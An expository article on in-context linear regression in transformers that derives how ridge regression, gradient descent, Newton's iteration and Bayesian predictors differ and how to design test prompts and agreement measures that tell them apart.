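# Designing test distributions that separate ridge regression, gradient descent and Bayesian predictors in transformer in-context learning

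## In-context linear regression and the predictors it is compared with

In-context learning is the ability of a trained sequence model to learn a new task from examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. For example, a language model given a few words with their translations, followed by one more word, will often translate that word correctly. In-context learning is hard to study in text because nobody can write down the distribution of tasks in a web-scale corpus or the best possible answer to a given input. Since 2022, some researchers have therefore trained transformers, the neural network architecture behind current language models, only on linear regression problems to see which known statistical procedure their predictions resemble.

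The candidate predictors are textbook methods such as least squares, ridge regression, a few steps of gradient descent, and a Bayesian posterior mean. On the usual test data, several of them give nearly the same predictions, and a well-trained transformer's predictions are close to all of those. Telling the candidates apart requires test data on which their predictions differ, and designing such data requires knowing exactly what each candidate computes.

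Researchers treat the predictor that a transformer matches as evidence about what happens inside the network. According to von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", a term from Hubinger and colleagues (2019) for networks that run their own optimisation procedure while computing an output. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, proposed more broadly that transformers implement standard learning algorithms implicitly. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, accept that transformers use an iterative solver but dispute that it is gradient descent. On the Bayesian account that Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) examined in *In-Context Learning Through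 the Bayesian Prism*, a good enough network should output the posterior mean whatever it does internally. Some of these studies also examine weights or hidden states, but all of them rely on comparing outputs. Matching outputs favour one account only if the rival accounts predict different outputs on the same inputs.

### The standard experiment

A task is one weight vector $w$ in $d$ dimensions. To build a prompt, the experimenter draws $w$ from a fixed distribution (the prior), draws input vectors $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ (the covariates) independently, usually from the isotropic Gaussian $N(0, I_d)$, and forms the labels

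$$y_i = w^\top x_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2),$$

with $\sigma = 0$ in the noiseless version. The prompt is the sequence $x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_n, y_n, x_{n+1}$, and the transformer has to predict $y_{n+1}$, the label of the last input, which is the query. Each prompt has its own task, so the only information about $w$ lies in the preceding pairs.

Training minimises the squared error averaged over every prefix of the prompt, up to a maximum of $K$ examples:

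$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{n=0}^{K}\bigl(f_\theta(x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_n, y_n, x_{n+1}) - y_{n+1}\bigr)^2\right].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the transformer and $\theta$ its parameters. A causal mask stops each position from attending to later ones, so a single forward pass yields all $K+1$ predictions. One network must therefore act as an estimator at every sample size, including those at which the examples do not determine $w$.

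Garg, Tsipras and colleagues set up the original version in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). They used $d = 20$, drew both the inputs and the weight vector from $N(0, I_{20})$, and added no noise to the labels. Their network used the GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers, 8 attention heads and 9.5 million parameters. They trained it for 500,000 steps on batches of 64 fresh prompts, or 32 million distinct tasks. To speed up training, they used a curriculum that began with prompts of 11 pairs whose inputs were nonzero in only 5 of the 20 coordinates. Every 2,000 steps they added one coordinate and two pairs, reaching full-size prompts of 41 pairs after 30,000 steps.

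Garg and colleagues divide the squared error by $d$, so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. On new prompts from the training distribution, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares has zero error from the twentieth example on, since 20 noiseless equations in general position determine 20 unknowns. The transformer is therefore close to least squares but not equal to it, and the gap is widest at 20 examples, where the problem first becomes solvable. Two cruder baselines, averaging the labels of the nearest inputs and estimating $w$ by the average of $y_i x_i$, did far worse.

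Memorization of the training tasks cannot explain these figures. Garg and colleagues calculated the error of a predictor that always picks the best match for the new task from 32 million random weight vectors, the number used in training. Its error was about 0.22, hundreds of times the network's error with 40 examples. The network must therefore combine the examples in the prompt in some general way.

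Later work keeps the design but changes the settings. Akyürek and colleagues mostly work in 8 dimensions and add label noise in some runs. Von Oswald and colleagues draw inputs uniformly from $[-1, 1]^{10}$, give 10 examples and score only the final prediction. For much of their work they also remove the softmax, the normalising function in the attention layers. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, use 8 dimensions, up to 16 examples and noise variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) uses the same dimension and noise level, but its network outputs a distribution for the next label, and the mean is taken as the prediction. These differences change which predictor is best, and therefore the standard against which an experimenter should judge the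 network.

### Least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent and Newton's iteration

Let $X$ be the $n \times d$ matrix whose rows are the example inputs, and let $y$ be the vector of their labels. Each of the four estimators computes a weight vector $\hat w$ from $X$ and $y$ and predicts $\hat w^\top x_{n+1}$.

Least squares takes the weight vector that best fits the examples and, if several fit equally well, the shortest of them:

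$$\hat w_{\mathrm{LS}} = X^{+} y = (X^\top X)^{+} X^\top y,$$

where $^{+}$ denotes the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse. With at least $d$ examples in general position the pseudo-inverse of $X^\top X$ is the ordinary inverse. With fewer examples than dimensions infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the minimum-norm rule picks one.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on length. It minimises $\lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ for some $\lambda > 0$, which gives

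$$\hat w_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

The ridge penalty shrinks the estimate toward zero, most strongly in directions about which the examples carry little information. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the ridge estimate converges to the minimum-norm least-squares solution, even when $n < d$.

Gradient descent reaches a weight vector by small corrections. Start at $w_0 = 0$ and repeatedly step downhill on half the summed squared error, with step size $\eta$:

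$$w_{j+1} = w_j + \eta X^\top (y - X w_j), \qquad w_k = \eta \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} (I - \eta X^\top X)^j X^\top y.$$

The second formula unrolls the first and gives $k$-step gradient descent in closed form. Every iterate is a linear combination of the example inputs, so if $\eta$ is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X$, the iterates converge to the minimum-norm solution, the same point as before. Gradient descent differs from the other candidates in its predictions after a limited number of steps.

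The first step explains why anyone thought of gradient descent here. From zero, $w_1 = \eta X^\top y$, and the prediction is

$$w_1^\top x_{n+1} = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \, \langle x_i, x_{n+1} \rangle.$$

An attention layer computes a very similar sum. It scores earlier positions by their inner products with the current one and adds up their contents, weighted by those scores. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that one attention layer without softmax can reproduce one gradient step exactly, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the same sum as the reason the analogy is more than superficial. Garg and colleagues had already tested one member of this family. Their estimate of $w$ by the average of $y_i x_i$ is a single gradient step from zero with $\eta = 1/n$, and it performed much worse than their 12-layer network.

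Rejecting one-step gradient descent does not rule out other versions, because the number of steps $k$ and the step size $\eta$ are both free. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) reports that four gradient steps with $\eta = 0.5$ give a test error comparable to that of a small trained transformer, 0.000058. Yet the network seems too small to carry out four steps by the known construction, so the similar errors are poor evidence that it runs those steps. A fair test chooses $k$ and $\eta$ on ordinary prompts and keeps them fixed on the unusual ones.

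Newton's iteration, the candidate that Fu and colleagues favour, approximates the inverse of $S = X^\top X$ and then multiplies by $X^\top y$:

$$M_0 = \alpha S, \qquad M_{j+1} = 2M_j - M_j S M_j, \qquad \hat w_j = M_j X^\top y.$$

The starting scale $\alpha$ must be positive and strictly below 2 divided by the square of the largest eigenvalue of $S$. (Fu and colleagues write the limiting value itself, at which the first update would zero out the leading direction.) Because $I - M_{j+1}S = (I - M_j S)^2$, each Newton step squares the fraction of error remaining in each direction. If 90% of the error in a direction remains at the start, about a millionth remains after seven steps, since $0.9^{128} \approx 10^{-6}$. Gradient descent that removes a tenth of the error per step needs 128 steps for the same reduction.

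The gap between gradient descent and Newton's iteration widens on badly scaled inputs. Let $\kappa$ be the condition number, the largest eigenvalue of the inputs' second-moment matrix divided by the smallest. To reach accuracy $\epsilon$, gradient descent needs on the order of $\kappa \log(1/\epsilon)$ steps, and Newton's iteration needs on the order of $\log \kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$. Both converge to the minimum-norm least-squares solution, so comparing their final outputs can separate them only if at least one has stopped early.

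These two families are less distinct than their formulas suggest. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their deeper networks beat plain gradient descent by correcting for curvature from layer to layer. Fu and colleagues note that Vladymyrov and colleagues later built a variant of gradient descent that implicitly approximates the inverse and converges as fast as Newton's method. Evidence against plain $k$-step gradient descent, as defined above, is therefore not evidence against gradient-based procedures in general.

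All four estimators depend on the examples only through $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$. Shuffling the examples changes neither quantity, so it does not change any estimator's prediction. A shuffling test could therefore show that a transformer differs from all four estimators, but it could not distinguish the estimators from one another.

### The Bayes predictor, and why it is ridge regression under a Gaussian prior

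The last candidate follows from the training objective. Fix everything in the prompt and call it $C$. For any prediction $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f - y_{n+1})^2 \mid C\bigr] = \bigl(f - \mathbb{E}[y_{n+1} \mid C]\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y_{n+1} \mid C).$$

The variance does not depend on $f$, so the best prediction is the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[y_{n+1} \mid C]$. Because the noise has mean zero and the inputs are independent of $w$, this equals $\mathbb{E}[w \mid X, y]^\top x_{n+1}$, the inner product of the posterior mean weight vector and the query. This is the Bayes predictor for the given prior and noise level. The argument holds at each prompt length, so the same rule minimises every term of the training objective.

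A network that minimised the training objective perfectly would match the Bayes predictor on the prompts that training produces. Panwar and colleagues use this ideal as their reference point. The objective barely constrains the network's predictions on prompts that training rarely produces, and many of the informative tests use such prompts.

Now let the prior be $N(0, \tau^2 I)$ and the noise Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule the posterior density of $w$ is proportional to likelihood times prior:

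$$p(w \mid X, y) \;\propto\; \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[\lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\lVert w \rVert^2\right]\right).$$

The square bracket is the ridge objective with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. Completing the square rewrites it as

$$(w - \hat w_\lambda)^\top (X^\top X + \lambda I)(w - \hat w_\lambda) + \text{a constant},$$

where $\hat w_\lambda$ is the ridge estimate from above. The posterior is therefore a Gaussian centred on $\hat w_\lambda$, and its mean is the ridge estimate. Akyürek and colleagues state the result in this form, and Raventós and colleagues derive the case $\tau = 1$, where $\lambda = \sigma^2$. The value of $\lambda$ is no longer free: it is the noise variance relative to the spread of plausible weights. As Zhao puts the intuition, more noise means more shrinkage toward zero, and a wider prior gives the data more say.

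The derivation does not use the distribution of the inputs. Ridge regression at $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ and the Bayes predictor for this prior and noise level are the same function of $X$, $y$ and the query, so they agree on every prompt, including those with skewed inputs, sparse inputs, three examples in 20 dimensions, inputs a hundred times too large, or labels that no linear function could have produced. No choice of inputs can separate them, so a transformer's outputs cannot show which of the two it computes.

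The two come apart only if the Bayes predictor assumes a different prior or a different noise model. Even another Gaussian prior will do. For $w \sim N(\mu, \Sigma)$ the posterior mean, which *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) writes out, is

$$\hat w = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 \Sigma^{-1}\right)^{-1}\left(X^\top y + \sigma^2 \Sigma^{-1}\mu\right).$$

Under a Gaussian prior with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the Bayes predictor is ridge regression with a matrix in place of the single number $\lambda$, and it shrinks toward $\mu$ instead of zero. Ordinary ridge regression is the Bayes predictor only if $\mu$ is zero and $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity. Non-Gaussian priors give predictors that differ more from ridge regression. For example, the posterior mean under a sparse prior is not linear in the labels when the inputs are held fixed, as ridge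 regression is. A prior that is uniform over a finite task pool gives the pool predictor, which uses a weighted average of the weight vectors in the pool.

If the training and test noise levels differ, the Bayes predictor for each level is still ridge regression, but with a different $\lambda$. Testing at a new noise level can show which $\lambda$ best matches the network's predictions, but it does not make ridge and Bayes easier to separate. If the noise level varies from prompt to prompt during training, no single $\lambda$ is optimal, and the Bayes predictor is no longer ridge regression with a fixed penalty.

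The noiseless experiment of Garg and colleagues is the limiting case $\sigma \to 0$. When the labels are exact, the posterior is confined to the weight vectors that fit all the examples, and its mean is the one closest to the origin, which is the minimum-norm least-squares solution. Least squares, ridge regression with a vanishing penalty and the Bayes predictor are therefore the same function here, and gradient descent and Newton's iteration approach it with more steps. The low errors reported in 2022 were good evidence that a transformer can solve the problem, but almost none about which of these predictors best describes it.

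### Why papers quote different values of lambda

The identity $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ presumes that the squared errors enter the ridge objective as a sum. Many papers use an average. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

and draw the weights from $N(0, I/d)$, so that the typical size of a label does not grow with the dimension. Their Bayes-optimal penalty is $\lambda = d\sigma^2/n$. Multiplying the objective by $2n$ recovers the summed form with penalty $n\lambda = d\sigma^2$, and since $\tau^2 = 1/d$ this is again $\sigma^2/\tau^2$.

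| Source | Squared error | Prior over tasks | Optimal λ as stated | Same penalty on summed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | sum | N(0, τ²I) | σ²/τ² | σ²/τ² |
| Raventós and colleagues | sum | N(0, I) | σ² | σ² |
| Bai and colleagues | average, halved | N(0, I/d) | dσ²/n | dσ² |

With $d = 8$, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and 16 examples, the optimal penalty on summed errors is 0.25 under the prior $N(0, I)$ and 2 under $N(0, I/d)$. Averaging the errors changes the second penalty to 0.125 but leaves the predictor the same. The two priors lead to different predictors because the noiseless part of a label has variance 8 under $N(0, I)$ and 1 under $N(0, I/d)$, while the noise is the same. For inputs with unit variance in every direction, the optimal penalty on summed errors is $d$ divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, which gives $8/32 = 0.25$ and $8/4 = 2$ here. The signal-to-noise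 ratio is therefore convenient for comparing experiments.

Step sizes need the same conversion. A step of size $\eta$ on the averaged, halved error equals a step of size $\eta/n$ on half the summed error, so a fixed $\eta$ in one convention changes with prompt length in the other. Conversion mistakes matter most for the penalty, because the Bayes-optimal $\lambda$ on averaged errors falls as $1/n$. If an experimenter uses averaged errors and fits one constant $\lambda$ to a transformer's predictions across all prompt lengths, the fitted predictor is Bayes-optimal at one length at most. The experimenter may then mistake the transformer's mismatch with this predictor for a departure from Bayesian behaviour.

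## Why isotropic Gaussian prompts hide the differences, and how to measure disagreement

Least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent and Newton's iteration differ only in how much of the least-squares estimate they keep along each direction of the input space. Comparing them direction by direction gives a short formula for the gap between any two on a given prompt, which can be used to find prompts that make the gap large.

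### One shrinkage factor per direction

The singular value decomposition breaks the input matrix into orthogonal directions:

$$X = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

The unit vectors $v_i$ are the principal directions of the example inputs. The squared singular value $s_i^2$ is the sum of the squared inputs along $v_i$, so a large $s_i$ means that the examples carry a lot of information about the weight in that direction. Each $u_i$ is a unit vector with one entry per example. The least-squares coefficient along $v_i$ is $c_i = u_i^\top y / s_i$, and every estimator here multiplies it by a number that depends only on $s_i$:

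$$\hat w = \sum_{i:\, s_i > 0} g(s_i)\, c_i\, v_i .$$

The number $g$ is the shrinkage factor.

| Estimator | Shrinkage factor g(s) |
|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 |
| Ridge regression | s² / (s² + λ) |
| k-step gradient descent | 1 − (1 − ηs²)^k |
| Newton's iteration, j steps | 1 − (1 − αs⁴)^(2^j) |

The ridge factor comes from dividing by $s^2 + \lambda$ where least squares divides by $s^2$. The gradient descent factor comes from the closed form for $w_k$, a truncated geometric series whose full sum is $1/s^2$. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* describes gradient descent as implicit division using only multiplication and addition. For Newton's iteration, $1-\alpha s^4$ is the fraction of error at the start.

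Now suppose that all the singular values of a prompt equal $s$. Then every estimator in the table returns a multiple of $X^\top y$, and the estimators can differ only in the multiplier. A single gradient step with step size $\eta = 1/(s^2+\lambda)$ gives exactly the ridge estimate, which is also the Bayes estimate for a Gaussian prior.

### The disagreement formula

Take two estimators $A$ and $B$ with factors $g_A$ and $g_B$. Their weight vectors differ by $(g_A - g_B)\,c_i$ along $v_i$. If the labels follow $y = Xw + \varepsilon$, the least-squares coefficient is the true weight plus noise:

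$$c_i = v_i^\top w + \frac{u_i^\top \varepsilon}{s_i}.$$

Under the prior $N(0, \tau^2 I)$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, this coefficient has variance $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/s_i^2$, and the coefficients of different directions are uncorrelated. For a query with $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = I$, the expected squared difference between the two predictions is the expected squared distance between the two weight vectors. The disagreement on a prompt with inputs $X$ is therefore

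$$D(A,B) = \sum_{i:\, s_i>0} \bigl(g_A(s_i) - g_B(s_i)\bigr)^2 \left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{s_i^2}\right).$$

The rule for designing a test follows directly: give the inputs the amounts of variance at which the two factors differ.

A two-dimensional example has $\lambda = \tau^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$, and compares ridge regression with one gradient step of size $\eta = 1/11$. If $X^\top X = \mathrm{diag}(10, 10)$, both factors are $10/11 \approx 0.909$ in both directions and the disagreement is zero. Now move the same total variance around, so that $X^\top X = \mathrm{diag}(19, 1)$. Ridge keeps 0.95 of the strong coefficient and 0.50 of the weak one. The gradient step overshoots in the strong direction, where its factor is 1.73, and barely moves in the weak one, where it is 0.09. The disagreement is

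$$(1.73-0.95)^2\left(1+\tfrac{1}{19}\right) + (0.50-0.09)^2\,(1+1) \approx 0.64 + 0.33 = 0.97,$$

almost as large as the prior variance of one weight. Between $s^2 = 0$ and $s^2 = 10$ the gap between the two factors peaks at 0.49, near $s^2 = 2.3$. Above 10 it grows without limit.

The query distribution also matters, because a query with covariance $\Sigma_q$ multiplies each term of the sum by $v_i^\top \Sigma_q v_i$. If the query comes from the same skewed distribution as the examples, the weak direction gets little weight, and a large difference between estimators there may barely show in the predictions. Combining skewed examples with an isotropic query makes this difference easier to see.

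### How equal the singular values of isotropic prompts are

Isotropic Gaussian inputs have equal variance in every direction of the distribution, but a prompt is a finite sample from it. For large $n$ and $d$, the Marchenko–Pastur law of random matrix theory puts the eigenvalues of $X^\top X/n$ between $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. The predicted condition number of $X^\top X$ is then

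$$\left(\frac{1+\sqrt{d/n}}{1-\sqrt{d/n}}\right)^2 .$$

With 40 examples in 5 dimensions, the condition number of the sample covariance is about 4.4. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the longest prompts in the experiment of Garg and colleagues, it is about 34. Reducing it to 2 in 20 dimensions would take roughly 680 examples. Standard prompts are therefore far from the case in which one gradient step can approximate ridge regression.

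How much the remaining spread helps depends on which two predictors one wants to separate. For one gradient step against least squares, without noise and with $\tau = 1$, averaging the formula over isotropic Gaussian inputs gives a best step size of $1/(n+d+1)$. With at least $d$ examples, the disagreement that remains, divided by $d$, is

$$\frac{d+1}{n+d+1}.$$

In 8 dimensions this is 0.53 at 8 examples and still 0.18 at 40, even with the best step size for each prompt length.

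In their noiseless experiment, Akyürek and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on isotropic prompts of 40 pairs in 8 dimensions. They compared its predictions with those of least squares, ridge regression, one step of batch gradient descent, one pass of stochastic gradient descent (which updates on one example at a time) and two nearest-neighbour rules. For almost any number of examples, the network's squared difference from least squares, divided by $d$, was below 0.01. The other predictors fitted considerably worse. Given the calculation above, a gap of 0.01 from least squares is small enough to reject a single gradient step, even on isotropic prompts.

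Close agreement with least squares on long isotropic prompts does not rule out a small ridge penalty. At 40 examples in 8 dimensions, the squared singular values are around 40, so a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ removes about 0.25% of each coefficient. The resulting disagreement with least squares is of order $10^{-5}$ per dimension, a thousand times smaller than the stated bound on the network's own deviation. Long isotropic prompts therefore separate accurate solvers from inaccurate ones, but provide very little evidence about which accurate solver a network resembles. Prompts with about as many examples as dimensions distinguish accurate solvers better, because some singular values are then close to zero.

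### Slow gradient descent stays close to ridge on any inputs

It would be natural to conclude that skewed inputs can always separate gradient descent from ridge regression. For gradient descent in many small steps that is wrong, and there is a theorem to that effect. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, studied gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. If $T = k\eta$ is the total distance travelled, measured as step size times number of steps, the shrinkage factor becomes $1 - e^{-Ts^2}$. No choice of $T$ makes this equal to $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$ for all $s$. But with $T = 1/\lambda$ the two curves have a similar shape: they agree at both extremes and never differ by more than 0.20, with the largest gap near $s^2 = 2.5\lambda$. (Ali and colleagues scale $\lambda$ and time by $n$, and the two scalings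 cancel here.)

Ali and colleagues compared the two estimators by their risk, the expected squared distance from the true weights. The risk has a bias part, from shrinking the true coefficient, and a variance part, from fitting noise. Their proof bounds each part with an elementary inequality for $x = Ts^2 \ge 0$:

$$e^{-x} \le \frac{1}{1+x}, \qquad 1 - e^{-x} \le 1.2985\,\frac{x}{1+x}.$$

The first inequality shows that gradient flow never has more bias than ridge at $T = 1/\lambda$. The second, after squaring, shows that its variance is at most 1.6862 times ridge's. The risk of gradient flow is therefore at most 1.6862 times that of ridge at every point along the path, whatever the input matrix. If both are optimally tuned, the ratio of their average risks under an isotropic prior lies between 1 and 1.2147.

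The second bound also limits how much gradient flow and ridge can disagree. A ratio of risks does not generally do this, since two estimators can be equally wrong in different ways. But under a Gaussian prior, optimally tuned ridge is the Bayes predictor, so any other predictor's extra error is exactly its disagreement with ridge. For gradient flow, that disagreement is therefore at most 21.47% of ridge's own error. The proof uses the same stopping time, $T = \tau^2/\sigma^2$, for every input matrix, so skewing the inputs cannot push gradient flow stopped at that time past this limit. The result also holds for prediction error with any query covariance.

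In practice the gap can be much smaller than the bound. With 500 isotropic Gaussian examples in 1,000 dimensions, Ali and colleagues found that the ratio of the two minimum risks was 1.0036, so the disagreement was about 0.4% of the ridge error. The bound is also tighter with momentum. Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022) proved in *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping* that the optimally tuned ratio for a continuous-time version with momentum is at most 1.035.

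These results do not apply to the single large step in the example above, which is far from the continuous limit, but they do limit what we can conclude from rejecting "gradient descent". For its step sizes to sum to $1/\lambda$ while $\eta s^2$ stays below 1 in the strongest direction, gradient descent needs more than $s_{\max}^2/\lambda$ steps. With 16 examples in 8 dimensions and $\lambda = 0.25$, that is about 190 steps. One can doubt that a network with a dozen layers performs that many, but this doubt rests on the network's capacity, and its outputs alone provide little evidence either way.

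Ali and colleagues show that, with a small enough step size, each iterate of gradient descent exactly solves a ridge problem with a matrix penalty that is stronger in directions where the inputs vary little. Gradient flow is likewise the Bayes estimator for a particular Gaussian prior. But that prior depends on the prompt's inputs, so no single prior over tasks reproduces early-stopped gradient flow across different prompts.

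### Ways of measuring agreement

Akyürek and colleagues use two measures. Their squared prediction difference is the disagreement defined above, averaged over prompts and queries:

$$\mathrm{SPD}(A,B) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(A(D)(x') - B(D)(x'))^2\bigr],$$

where $D$ is the set of examples and $x'$ the query. The second, which they call implicit linear weight difference, works on weights. Since a transformer has no explicit weight vector, they hold the examples fixed, collect the network's predictions on many queries, fit a linear function to those predictions, and compare the fitted weights with those of the other predictor.

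For two linear predictors and isotropic queries, the squared prediction difference equals the weight difference. If the network's prediction is not linear in the query, its squared prediction difference from a linear candidate equals the weight difference plus the variance that the linear fit leaves unexplained. Akyürek and colleagues measured this unexplained variance and found that, with fewer examples than dimensions, their network was not purely linear and became more linear as examples accumulated. The weight difference can therefore be small even when the network makes predictions that no linear estimator would make, so a study that reports implied weights should also report the quality of the linear fit.

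Fu and colleagues prefer cosine similarity. They collect a predictor's errors at every prompt length into one vector, then compute the cosine of the angle between two predictors' error vectors. They do the same with implied weights. They chose cosines because the errors are often tiny, and they report that Euclidean distance led to the same observations.

Cosine similarity has two weaknesses here. The first is that it ignores size. With $X^\top X = \mathrm{diag}(10,10)$, a gradient step of $\eta = 1/100$ keeps a tenth of each coefficient and ridge keeps nine tenths, yet the cosine between their weights is exactly 1. The second is that errors pooled over prompt lengths can look similar even when the predictors are very different. In the noiseless 20-dimensional experiment, least squares makes errors only at the first 19 lengths, where all the predictors miss the undetermined part of $w$. Even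 a predictor that always answers zero has an error similarity of roughly 0.5 with least squares, so the reported values are better compared with 0.5 than with zero.

Research comparing in-context learning with fine-tuning in language models also needs reference points. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found that untrained networks scored slightly higher than ordinary gradient descent on one published similarity score. It also argues that the size of an update should not drive such a score, because changing the learning rate changes that size. This is reasonable if the learning rate is arbitrary. In the regression setting, however, once $\eta$ is fixed, the size of the prediction is part of what gradient descent predicts, so ignoring it discards evidence.

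*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) uses a different reference point. It compares the gap between in-context learning and gradient descent with how much in-context learning varies when the same examples are reordered. With four in-context examples from a news classification dataset, the gap was substantial by that standard. The comparison suits linear regression particularly well, because shuffling the examples changes none of the candidates' predictions. If shuffling changes a transformer's predictions, then its squared distance from any candidate, averaged over orders, is at least half the mean squared difference between two shuffles. Also, a finding from one training run may not hold for another. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work in which adversarial prompts built for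 one transformer transferred poorly to transformers trained from other random seeds, and to classical algorithms.

### How free parameters manufacture a match

Ridge regression with a free $\lambda$ is a family of predictors, and so is gradient descent with a free $\eta$ and $k$. Consider again the prompts with $X^\top X = \mathrm{diag}(19,1)$, and suppose that a transformer computes ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ exactly. A researcher wants to know whether gradient descent describes the transformer.

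| Gradient descent candidate | How the researcher chose it | Factors (strong, weak) | Disagreement with ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, η = 1/11 | best fit at diag(10,10) | 1.73, 0.09 | 0.97 |
| k = 1, η = 0.052 | refitted at diag(19,1) | 0.99, 0.05 | 0.40 |
| k = 10, η = 0.067 | both refitted at diag(19,1) | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.003 |

Refitting the step size on the test prompts removes more than half of the disagreement, and refitting the number of steps as well removes nearly all of it. The last candidate fits closely because it has two adjustable numbers to match two shrinkage factors, so the fit is weak evidence for gradient descent. On the prompts with $\mathrm{diag}(10,10)$, where the first candidate matched ridge exactly, this ten-step candidate disagrees with ridge by 0.018, six or seven times its disagreement on the prompts used to fit it.

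The remedy is again to choose $\lambda$, $\eta$ and $k$ on one distribution and test them unchanged on another. If the prompt length varies, the researcher also has to specify whether the step size is constant for summed or averaged errors. The step size can instead be recomputed from each prompt, for example from its largest singular value, but this defines a different predictor, which the researcher has to choose before seeing the test results.

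For each layer of the transformer, Fu and colleagues choose the number of steps $k$ that maximises similarity on the distribution used for the comparison. At later layers, the best-matching gradient descent is about as similar to the transformer as Newton's iteration is, as one would expect of methods that all converge to least squares. Their evidence against gradient descent is how fast the best $k$ grows from one layer to the next, a pattern that is harder to produce by tuning than a single high similarity.

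The other safeguard is to report how much the candidates disagree with each other, alongside how much the network disagrees with each of them. Suppose a network differs from least squares by 0.01 and from ridge by 0.0101. If the two candidates differ from each other by only $10^{-5}$, the ranking is almost meaningless, because a small approximation error could reverse it. The square root of the disagreement obeys the triangle inequality, so if the candidates differ by 0.5, at least one of the network's two measurements must be wrong. The same inequality implies that a network must be closer to one candidate if its disagreement with that candidate is less than a quarter of the disagreement between the two candidates.

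### Statistical designs for telling models apart

Statisticians have worked on this kind of problem since the 1960s, for experiments in which each observation costs money. Hunter and Reiner proposed in 1965 to fit both rival models to the data so far and take the next observation where, in the wording of *Robust Discrimination Designs*, the squared difference between the fitted models is largest. Atkinson and Fedorov introduced the criterion now called T-optimality in 1975. Dette and Titoff (2009), in *Optimal discrimination designs*, state it as follows. Fix one model $\eta_1(x)$ as the truth, let the rival $\eta_2(x, \theta)$ have free parameters $\theta$, and choose the distribution $\xi$ of measurement points to maximise

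$$\Delta(\xi) = \min_\theta \int \bigl(\eta_1(x) - \eta_2(x,\theta)\bigr)^2 \, d\xi(x).$$

The formula handles the rival's free parameters in the classical way, by taking a minimum over them. It therefore measures only the gap that remains after the rival has been fitted as closely as possible on the proposed design.

In one of Dette and Titoff's examples, the true model is the cubic $1 + x + x^3$ and the rival is any straight line, with $x$ between −1 and 1. The line with the smallest maximum error is $1 + 1.75x$. Its error reaches that maximum, 1/4, at −1, −1/2, 1/2 and 1, and every T-optimal design puts all its observations at those points. The T-optimality criterion then equals 1/16. Spreading the observations evenly over the interval gives only about 0.023, a little more than a third as much, because many of them fall where the line fits well. Isotropic prompts have the same defect when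 the rivals are ridge regression and well-tuned gradient descent.

For in-context regression, the design is a distribution $P$ over prompts, and the analogous problem is

$$\max_P \; \min_{k,\,\eta} \; D_P\bigl(\mathrm{ridge}_\lambda,\ \mathrm{GD}_{k,\eta}\bigr).$$

In the two-direction example, the inner minimum at $\mathrm{diag}(19,1)$ is 0.40 if gradient descent is restricted to one step, but at most 0.003 if it can take any number of steps. A single type of prompt is therefore a poor test when the number of steps is unrestricted. A mixture of prompts with different singular values is better because one pair $(k, \eta)$ has to fit all of them. Even so, the bound for gradient flow limits how well any mixture can separate the predictors if $k$ can be in the hundreds.

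T-optimality has limitations that also apply here. It is asymmetric because one of the models has to be assumed true (Harman and Müller, 2017, *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination*). A design that separates a given ridge predictor from all versions of gradient descent need not separate a given version of gradient descent from all ridge predictors. The best design also depends on the parameters of the model assumed to be true, and according to *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014), it can be very sensitive to a wrong guess. For more than two candidates, that paper describes a weighted sum over pairs, and *Optimal discriminating designs for several competing regression models* (2013) constructs designs without singling out a model in advance.

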